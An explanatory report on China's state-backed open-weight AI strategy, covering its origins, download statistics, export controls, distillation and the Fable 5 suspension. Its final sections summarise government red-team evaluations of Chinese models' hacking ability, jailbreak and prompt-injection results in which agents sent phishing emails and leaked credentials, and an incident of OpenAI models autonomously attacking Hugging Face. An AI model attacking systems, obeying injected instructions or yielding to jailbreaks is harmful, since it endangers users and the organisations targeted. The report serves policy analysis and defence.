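# China's state-backed open-source AI strategy: what it means for global AI governance and safety

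## What the strategy is, who directs it and how far the models have spread

Under China's open-source AI strategy, Chinese companies publish most of their strongest AI models for anyone to download free, and the state encourages this through its plans, technical standards and diplomacy. The best-known publishers are Alibaba, with its Qwen models, and the start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi) and Z.ai (maker of GLM). The practice drew wide attention abroad in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, and the American chip maker Nvidia had the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. The leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly sell access to their best models without releasing the models for download.

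Even the word "strategy" is open to dispute, since it implies that somebody in Beijing planned all this.

### What a developer gives away

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only by sending requests to the developer's service. A frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability available at the time, can be open-weight or closed.

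To meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of "open source", a developer must also give detailed information about the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, and found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. The Chinese flagship models are open-weight. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford's HAI institute and its DigiChina project, compared four leading Chinese model families and listed weights, architecture and code as open for each, with no mention of data. Chinese policy texts still call such models "open source".

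Developers also fit models with guardrails, meaning filters and training that make a model refuse harmful requests. Downloaded weights do not include the filters that run on the developer's servers. They do include the effects of refusal training, but a user can remove those by training the model further.

A developer also cannot take back a published model. It can delete the original page or put a stricter licence on the next version, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. The licences on Qwen3 and R1 expressly allow this sharing. The developer of a closed model can repair a dangerous flaw or switch the model off for every customer at once, whereas a repair to an open model reaches only those who choose to install it.

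### From a phrase in a plan to a national policy

The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, its drafters saw open collaboration as a way to pool the strengths of universities, companies and government. The plan came out five years before ChatGPT, when publishing the weights of large language models was not yet a policy question, so it is evidence of little more than a general disposition toward openness.

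The OpenAtom Foundation followed in June 2020. The advisory firm China Policy describes it as a non-profit backed by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; its founders include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Xie Shaofeng, its chair since March 2026, came from the ministry, where he had worked for two decades and had been chief engineer. OpenAtom incubates open-source projects, governs the communities around them and sits on national standards committees. Its involvement makes a project easier for state firms to buy, because the project no longer looks like one vendor's property.

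But OpenAtom is best known for its operating systems. Huawei built its phone system on OpenHarmony, and openEuler ran on 57.3% of newly installed Chinese servers in 2025. Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi reached users worldwide through Hugging Face rather than OpenAtom, and their developers uploaded the files themselves. OpenAtom's role in AI models is in standards. It belongs to a consortium with Alibaba Cloud and others that is drafting technical requirements for platforms that host open models.

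China's domestic policy began to focus seriously on open models only after DeepSeek's success. In March 2025 the country's economic planning agency said it aimed to develop a system of open-source models. That summer the government approved its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy, which encouraged universities to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when judging academic work. The city of Beijing's own plan under the initiative set a target of three to five home-grown base models by the end of 2025 and encouraged developers to make large models open. China's diplomats had started promoting open-source AI earlier, in the foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The ministry did so again in an action plan of July 2025, in clear contrast to American export controls. In July 2026 Xi Jinping launched the World AI Cooperation Organization,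 which gave these diplomatic efforts a formal institution.

The current five-year plan covers 2026 to 2030. Open release was already normal practice among China's large developers when the plan came out, so the plan cannot have started the practice.

### Who decides

Nathan Lambert, who tracks open models in the newsletter Interconnects, argued in its September 2025 article *On China's open source AI trajectory* that the open strategy was "likely set by companies" that wanted to catch up with American rivals and win the most users in the least time. He thought AI was probably a fringe issue for the government before DeepSeek's breakthrough.

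The dates mostly support him. DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, before any of the 2025 measures. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund with little or no direct state support, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, and Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after the company's V3 model had become well known. The motives of companies that switched to open release later are less clear. Baidu, whose chief executive had vocally supported closed models, and Moonshot both switched between February and July 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*. In those same months R1 was gaining users widely and officials were starting to praise open source, and either could have prompted the change.

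Meinhardt and colleagues credit the state more than Lambert does, but do not consider its role decisive. Public money funded the engineers' training and helped build the computing centres, and some local governments now fund open-source AI projects directly. Most state support, however, has gone into creating a favourable environment rather than subsidising open-weight developers specifically. They also see no guarantee that this support will last, and point to the crackdown on Chinese technology companies that began in late 2020. In October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in Announcement No. 48. The state could therefore very likely stop the open-weight releases, even though it probably did not start them.

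### Five motives

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper for the Indian think tank Takshashila, collects five explanations for open release. The explanations differ considerably in how much government involvement they require.

Low cost could explain the open releases without any state direction, because a developer gives up little by releasing a model that was cheap to make. Chinese laboratories save money by building on one another's published work and, according to their American rivals, by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Kotasthane and colleagues cite the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for training R1, but that sum excludes the base model on which R1 was built. They also put the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million, so low cost is a weaker explanation than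 the R1 figure suggests.

Companies also don't need government direction to undercut their competitors. A free model that is good enough for most jobs limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge. In March 2024, when his own models were still closed, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that a leading company would very likely be irrational to publish its model, but that laggards might do so to stir things up. By August 2025 he had published Kimi K2 and described the choice as part conviction, part market tactics. Meta had released its Llama models in the United States for similar reasons.

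Companies that own infrastructure have a motive to release free models, because doing so can help them sell it. Developers who start with a free Qwen model often end up renting Alibaba's servers to run it, and Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 34% in the September 2025 quarter. Kotasthane and colleagues extend the argument to solar panels and power equipment, which China would also sell more of if the whole world used more AI. Those sales would benefit the country but hardly benefit the laboratory that paid for the training, so this motive requires someone to plan for the country as a whole.

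AI developers depend on the state for capital, but that funding can lead to open models without any official having wanted them. Provincial governments issue vouchers that cover 20 to 50% of the cloud costs of training, and state-dominated banks turn captive household savings into cheap credit. The result resembles the glut in solar panels. Developers had registered 820 large models with the internet regulator by early 2026, and a price war on that scale makes free models the norm.

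The remaining explanation is prestige, which has a private and a geopolitical version. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, expressed the private one when he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing earns respect. In the geopolitical version, free models show that other countries need not depend on American suppliers. Only this version requires a government that wants the weights published. Kotasthane and colleagues allow that Beijing may have recognised the usefulness of a trend it had not started and then amplified it, which fits the order of events better than a plan directed from the top.

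They reject a sixth explanation, that Chinese laboratories publish weights because export controls leave them too few chips to serve customers themselves. Alibaba has the largest cloud in China and releases the most models, while start-ups with far fewer chips often tried to charge for access first. This is a good argument against scarcity as the general cause, but it is weaker for a company like DeepSeek, which has no cloud business and may well be glad to let others pay to run its models.

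### How far the models have spread

Nobody has a full count of an open model's users, because it runs on machines its maker can't monitor. Analysts instead estimate use from downloads, derivatives (new models made by retraining or compressing an existing one) and traffic through services that run models for customers.

Longpre and colleagues produced the most careful download figures. Using Hugging Face's internal logs, they counted one download per user per day and excluded models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading those long after people lose interest. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American developers for 15.8%. Unaffiliated users (33.8%) and online groups (23.8%) each had a larger share than either country. Many of these users and groups repackage models that companies have released,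 so the national shares understate each country's influence.

Later counts put China well in front. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads, but it did not describe filters like those of Longpre and colleagues, so the two percentages do not establish a trend. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models from November 2023 and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion total downloads and American models had 723 million, with Qwen alone at 942 million. In August, Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Qwen had been downloaded 3 billion times in six months. Lambert and Brand had measured 154 million Qwen downloads for February, which would come to less than a billion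 over six months. Growth may explain some of the difference, and a broader way of counting probably explains some of it too.

Counts of derivatives vary for a similar reason. In March 2026 Hugging Face had more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or over 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen. Hugging Face's August report, which Constellation Research quotes, gives 151,448, or 2.6 times Meta's total. Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000 is not limited to Hugging Face.

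*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Chinese open models averaged about 13% of use there over the year, slightly below the 13.7% for open models from elsewhere, while closed models from outside China took 70%. The study is the source of the most repeated claim about actual use, which Kotasthane and colleagues also make, that Chinese open models went from about 1% of the world's AI use to nearly 30% in a year. Those figures are the models' share of OpenRouter use at a weekly low of 1.2% in late 2024 and at a peak of nearly 30% reached in some weeks.

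OpenRouter also covers only a small share of model use. It handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, when OpenAI's service for developers alone averaged 8.6 trillion, according to *State of AI*, the announcement of the study by the venture capital firm a16z. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter as a source but judged it skewed towards models that are hard to get elsewhere. The Chinese share on the platform has kept growing, and by July 2026 the week's five most-used models were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

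Download counts are a poor guide to deployment because they can overstate or understate how much a model is used. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls them "a very noisy metric" because Hugging Face registers a download for any web request for a model's files. Test software repeatedly fetches small models that nobody then uses, and models with under 10 billion weights make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. But a bank or cloud provider can download a model once and serve millions of people from that copy. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash took 27% of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter within weeks of its release, without a matching rise in downloads.

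Scientific papers are a better check, because authors report which model they used. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and examined those that used a single family of models, where the choice reflects a preference rather than a wish to compare. In the first half of 2026, after adjustment for other differences between the papers, Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1% of those with authors at Chinese institutions and in 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. The 9.2% share is not negligible, but it is far below the dominance that the download charts suggest. Researchers, however, are not typical users. Chinese models also have major individual adopters, such as Singapore's national AI programme, which chose Qwen3 as the base for its flagship model.

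People disagree about how governments should view the released models. Some see them as an instrument of a rival state, which gains influence and weakens American export controls by giving them away. Others see them as a public good that gives capable AI to people and countries that could never afford to train their own. A third group sees an ordinary competitive challenge and thinks the best response is for Western developers to publish better open models. A fourth sees a shared risk, because a dangerous model that nobody can recall threatens China as much as anyone else, and wants Beijing and Western governments to cooperate on it.

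## Whether open models weaken US export controls, and how the West should respond

Since October 2022 the United States has barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, and it restricts the machines needed to make them. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, so the controls should slow Chinese AI and, above all, the Chinese military's use of it. Many in Washington also hope that controlling critical technologies will preserve America's overall lead. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* describes most of a decade of American strategy built on that idea. The policy has not been consistent. In December 2025 Washington approved exports of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

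Open release matters more for the aim of keeping America ahead in AI than for the aim of restricting the Chinese army. The army could obtain DeepSeek's models even if DeepSeek published nothing, so publication by itself does little to defeat controls aimed at the army. But free models can win Chinese companies users and influence around the world, which would make it harder for chip controls to keep America ahead.

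### Getting more from fewer chips

The fullest version of the argument is in *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. American companies have far more computing power. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion, although another estimate for China reached $98 billion. xAI trained Grok 4 with about 33 times as many operations as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Yet in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one composite of benchmarks, at a quarter of the price. Luong attributes much of China's ability to keep up to open release.

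When a company releases a model's weights, others can adapt the model with a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, adapted one of Alibaba's models to caption videos, and the resulting model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face in late 2025. Running a model also takes chips, which users can supply themselves if the weights are open. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot on their clouds, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. American data centres therefore serve Chinese models to the world, using chips that Chinese companies struggle to buy.

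Outside developers then improve the models at their own expense, and others build on those improvements. Luong calls this the digital loop. The paper also describes the exchange as unequal, since developers everywhere contribute to Chinese models while China's data security law restricts what Chinese companies can share abroad. Still, both sides benefit. DeepSeek popularised large open models that activate only the relevant parts of their network for each piece of text, and American laboratories could study its version for free.

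*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds that open weights give Chinese chipmakers a model to optimise their products for. A chip runs a model well only after engineers have tuned the software to that model's design, and for a closed model they would need the developer's cooperation. With published weights, a chipmaker such as Huawei can do this work alone and sell a chip and a model that already work together. That should raise demand for Chinese chips, but it does not help Chinese factories make more of them. Even Just Security, which argues that the chokepoint strategy is out of date, accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays.

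### Factories and data

Luong's second loop is in the physical economy. Luong argues that the most useful industrial models are small ones adapted to a single task, which need neither frontier training nor the best chips. A factory can, for example, take a free model, train it further on images from its own production line and use it to spot defects. This work produces data that nobody could collect from the internet, and those data improve the model so that it can do more of the work. China has an unmatched manufacturing base for this, and accounting standards issued in 2023 let its companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets. Chip controls don't affect any of this, so Luong concludes that the United States "could be targeting the wrong layer of the competition".

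The mechanism is plausible, but the paper has little evidence that it already works at scale. Its clearest example is a factory in Guangdong where cameras and AI cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved a little over 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. This doesn't show whether the factory's data improved anyone else's model. An open model running inside a factory sends nothing back to Alibaba, so other companies benefit only if the factory shares its data. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". The physical loop also depends more on cheap AI inside China than on releasing models openly to the world. A Chinese factory could do much the same with a closed model if the supplier agreed to adapt it.

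### Distillation

American companies complain most about distillation, in which a developer uses a stronger model's replies to train its own. CNAS describes four ways to do this. The stronger model can write examples for the weaker one to imitate, or set out its reasoning step by step so that the weaker model learns the method as well as the answer. It can also remove errors and duplicates from training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts at a hard task, such as rewriting a large program in another language, where no simple check separates good attempts from bad ones.

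Distillation is a common technique. Google uses it to make smaller, cheaper versions of its large Gemini models. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, published an article arguing that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based the attributions on IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot accounts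 to the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax case is the most detailed, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, because it competes with these companies and has long supported chip controls, which it argued for in the same post. The post describes the evidence but does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, which makes the general claim much more credible, though they are competitors too. The White House made the same accusation in an April 2026 memorandum, and that week a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese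 Research Details Distillation for Military Use* recounts that Moonshot faced the accusation again in July, when it released Kimi K3.

How much the Chinese companies gained is much less certain than whether they did it. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and points out that even a third of this would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens in the set of worked solutions that DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, so if they were of average length, its share was between 1.4 and 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 set. MiniMax and perhaps Moonshot therefore seem to have benefited a lot, and DeepSeek fairly little, at least from the activity that Anthropic detected.

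CNAS argues that capable companies in a highly competitive market would not invest so much in distillation unless it helped. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much distillation helps. CNAS concedes that measuring this directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. In April she told senators that there was strong evidence of distillation, but that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She explained that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model. Other factors matter at least as much, including the inventiveness of Chinese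 engineers and the theft of secrets by hackers and insiders. She warned that focusing too narrowly on distillation could draw effort away from other threats, and that some defences would also block legitimate customers. Her position fits the public evidence better than the claim that Chinese progress is mostly stolen.

Anthropic also argues that distillation makes chip controls more necessary, because distilling at scale takes advanced chips. This is partly right because a developer still has to train its model on the replies it collects. But Anthropic says in the same post that distillation delivers capabilities at a fraction of the usual cost. If so, a laboratory needs fewer chips to reach a given level. A laboratory that distils Claude can keep the resulting model private, but if it publishes the weights, every other developer can build on the capabilities it gained.

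### Why chips still matter

Open collaboration does not give a Chinese laboratory the chips for its next large training run, and somebody has to train a strong base model before anyone else can adapt it. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that Chinese developers smuggle American-designed chips and use overseas data centres to get round the controls, which suggests that they are still short of chips despite open collaboration. Their best models also still trail the best closed ones. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind, according to Gordon's *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026).

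Serving customers also takes chips. A developer that leaves serving to foreign cloud companies gains users but gives up much of the revenue that could have paid for its next model. Luong cites an estimate that American models received 93% of the world's visits to language-model websites in August 2025, when Chinese models were already overtaking American ones in downloads.

The controls therefore still hinder Chinese developers, though open release reduces the effect. Just Security similarly argues that controls may delay China's progress but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Any delay is hard to measure because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

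### What US law can reach

US export law barely restricts model weights once they are published. The main export regulations exclude technology and software that is freely available to the public, and a Chinese laboratory that uploads its own model is not exporting anything from the United States.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. But the rule exempted published weights, and *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this left most open-source development outside the controls. The exemption made little immediate difference, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open models of the time, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and would have fallen below the threshold anyway.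 The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to comply.

Closed models are easier to control because their developers can switch them off. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against a particular frontier model for the first time, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5, its best public model, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards and far fewer users. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff.

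Anthropic could not sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). Fable 5 had been public for three days. Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards that let it look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. ABC News reported that Fable 5 was widely available again, but that only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026).

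### The appeal of a model that nobody can switch off

Z.ai released a new open model, GLM-5.2, within days of the order and said that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Its shares rose by more than 30% in a day. In Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, the Dutch member of the European Parliament Bart Groothuis calls for European models and open weights as the alternative to "digital colonization". In the same article, the security executive Alex Stamos says that American companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models.

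Evidence that users switched is weaker. The four most-used models on OpenRouter were already Chinese in the week of the order, which came only on Friday evening. Price could also explain their popularity. Gordon puts a million tokens of output at $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. Z.ai's share price may have risen because of the order, the new model, or both. And 18 days is a short time for a company to replace the model its products are built on.

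The reactions also had less to do with China than Z.ai's message implied. South Korean developers wanted to build their own models, Emmanuel Macron proposed a joint effort with India, and an Austrian minister suggested bringing Anthropic to the European Union, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. All three wanted control over their own access. A Chinese open model offers some of that control, because Beijing cannot disable a downloaded copy. But Beijing could block the next version's release, and customers who use the model through a Chinese company's servers have no more protection than Anthropic's customers had. Forrester's *Total Recall* says a European or Chinese model "carries its own export-control exposure" and advises companies against relying on any single supplier.

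### Restrict, compete or limit

One response is to restrict Chinese models. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek's app from government devices in early 2025, and a bill introduced in Congress that June proposed to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. The case for such rules is strongest for the app, which sends users' data to China. An agency that runs downloaded weights on its own machines avoids that problem, though it may have others. Washington was also considering blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies while Fable 5 was offline, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*.

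Blacklisting has a poor record of stopping releases. In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can sell to a company, but Z.ai has kept publishing models. CNAS wants the government to test Chinese models and restrict their developers' access to chips and American models, rather than ban the Chinese models or ignore them. The Commerce Department moved in this direction on 16 November 2026 with a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips. This approach seems more promising than a ban because it targets something the United States can still withhold. If the United States had banned Chinese models in June, foreigners could still have downloaded GLM-5.2, but Americans, who had lost Fable 5, could not have used it as a substitute.

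Another response is to publish better American open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls open models important to American leadership and proposes easier access to computing power for those who build them. Lambert's ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project campaigns for American laboratories devoted to building such models. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, and Nvidia released Nemotron 3 in March 2026. Just Security supports this approach, arguing that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models anyway, so limits on American ones would push them towards China's.

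In March 2026 Luong was still unsure how healthy America's commercial open-model ecosystem was overall, and found no American initiative that matched the scale or coordination of China's. American open models also help Chinese developers as much as they help anyone else. Meta, once the leading American publisher of open models, has moved towards closed ones, partly because it feared that Chinese laboratories were using Llama to catch up.

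The June order gives foreign customers more reason to want a strong American open model, because Washington could not have taken it away from them. It also makes such models less attractive to the US government, which has to accept that it cannot recall them if it wants them to spread. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, the Commerce Department could have done nothing useful when Amazon's report arrived.

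People who cannot accept this for the most capable models favour limits on open release, regardless of the developer's country. Mark Zuckerberg has reportedly said that Meta would not publish models capable of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Anthropic objected to the June order but said that the government should have a statutory power to block unsafe deployments, which would presumably include open releases.

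Limits on open models would hinder research. CSET compared more than 250 papers that required access to a model's weights with over 130 that used closed models. Of the eight broad kinds of use it found, five were possible only with the weights and two mostly required them. Researchers using closed models did almost nothing except send prompts and study the replies. American organisations contributed to 64% of the papers that used open models, so a broad restriction would considerably harm American science. A narrow one would do less harm, since many of these studies could use models somewhat behind the frontier.

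The larger difficulty is that Washington can restrict only its own developers. Officials withdrew Fable 5 over one partial way around its safeguards. If they applied the same standard to open models, whose safeguards any user can remove, they could hardly approve the release of an American open model that capable. Chinese laboratories could still release such models unless Beijing imposed a similar limit.

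## How dangerous the released models are

People who call Chinese open-weight models dangerous can mean three different things. Criminals could download the models and use them to attack others. Companies that build products on the models could inherit weaknesses they don't know about. The models could carry Chinese state censorship to readers abroad who don't know which model they are using. Banning DeepSeek from government computers may protect officials from a flawed or censored model, but it doesn't stop criminals from downloading it.

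### What Kimi K3 could do for a hacker

The best evidence on misuse concerns hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test models, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 days before the company was due to publish the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only two tests because the way Moonshot hosted the model prevented fuller testing.

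One of them, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can build a working attack from a known vulnerability in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It has 41 tasks, and a model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never reached the final stage, which the leading American models reached in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

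The other test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, had reached step 11.

K3 is therefore well behind the best American models at hacking, but it is good enough to cause harm. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody had given it a way in. An attacker can also keep trying, and if the true success rate is one in ten, 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Real attacks would be harder because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting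 off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker.

K3's guardrails did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but ordinary customers can't switch them off. The gap between what a criminal can get from K3 and from a public American model is therefore probably smaller than the gap in their scores.

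Other Chinese models refuse just as little. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got round this by asking again, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Chinese models are also cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of a full run on the simulated network at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

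The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tested a newer version of V4-Pro at DeepSeek's request and found that it beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks (*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, 2026). Concordia thought the model might help people solve problems in the laboratory or interpret DNA sequences. That is a reason for concern, but good benchmark scores don't show that a novice could make a pathogen with the model's help.

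### How long defenders have

If closed models always become dangerous first, defenders have some time to prepare before anyone can download an equally dangerous model. Estimates of that time depend on what testers measure.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days an open model took to match a score that a closed model had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on general ability, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. The lag in hacking is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, and AISI had estimated four to seven months that summer.

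If an American company released a closed model on 1 January, an open model of equal general ability would follow around 4 April, by Raschka's count. An open model equally good at hacking would follow in July or at the start of August, by Epoch AI's estimate. At the short end of AISI's range, it could arrive at the start of May.

In the meantime, a software company with access to the closed model can use it to search its own code for flaws, fix them and send customers an update. Finding the flaws may take only days, but getting every hospital and town council to install the update takes much longer, and some never will. AISI therefore recommends investing in basic security as well as AI-assisted defence, which is sensible because basic security also helps against flaws nobody has found yet.

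Publishing a fix also creates a risk. Projects such as Firefox often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the correction to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed Z.ai's GLM 5.3 turning published fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed just one click from the victim. For flaws like these, defenders may have only the days between publishing a fix and shipping it, however far open models trail overall.

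The lag is also most useful to those who can use the best closed models. After the June restrictions, only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5, so a bank in Brazil would benefit much less from a six-month lag than an approved American bank would.

The lag may not stay at six months. AISI had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the following summer. However, the later figure comes from just two open models, and AISI warned that it cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The lag could shorten through distillation, or lengthen if chips run short or if developers hold models back or remove dangerous skills. It is safer for defenders to plan for the short end of the range, because a defender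 who plans around the average will be late whenever an open model arrives early.

### What defenders gain from open models

Defenders can use open models too. An organisation can run one on its own machines to search its software for flaws without showing the code to an outside company. Moonshot argues that open models therefore let more organisations check and secure their own software, including neglected older systems, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

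In July 2026, OpenAI models autonomously tried to hack into Hugging Face. The company fended off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models, The Decoder reported. This shows that open models can help defenders, but one case doesn't show that they help defenders more than attackers.

Open weights also help safety researchers, including AISI's own transparency team. Researchers can, for example, use the weights to look for the internal causes of a model's behaviour.

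Openness probably helps some defenders on balance and harms others. A large technology company can find and fix flaws faster than most criminals can exploit them. A small firm with old software and no security staff gains little from a free model and is the sort of target that K3 could attack. Open release is therefore likely to widen the gap between well-defended and badly defended organisations, even if it makes some software safer.

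### Risks to companies that build on the models

A company that builds an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, has to worry about instructions that an attacker could hide in the emails or web pages the agent reads. A badly trained model may follow those instructions instead of its user's.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, an updated R1, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulations, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, the updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

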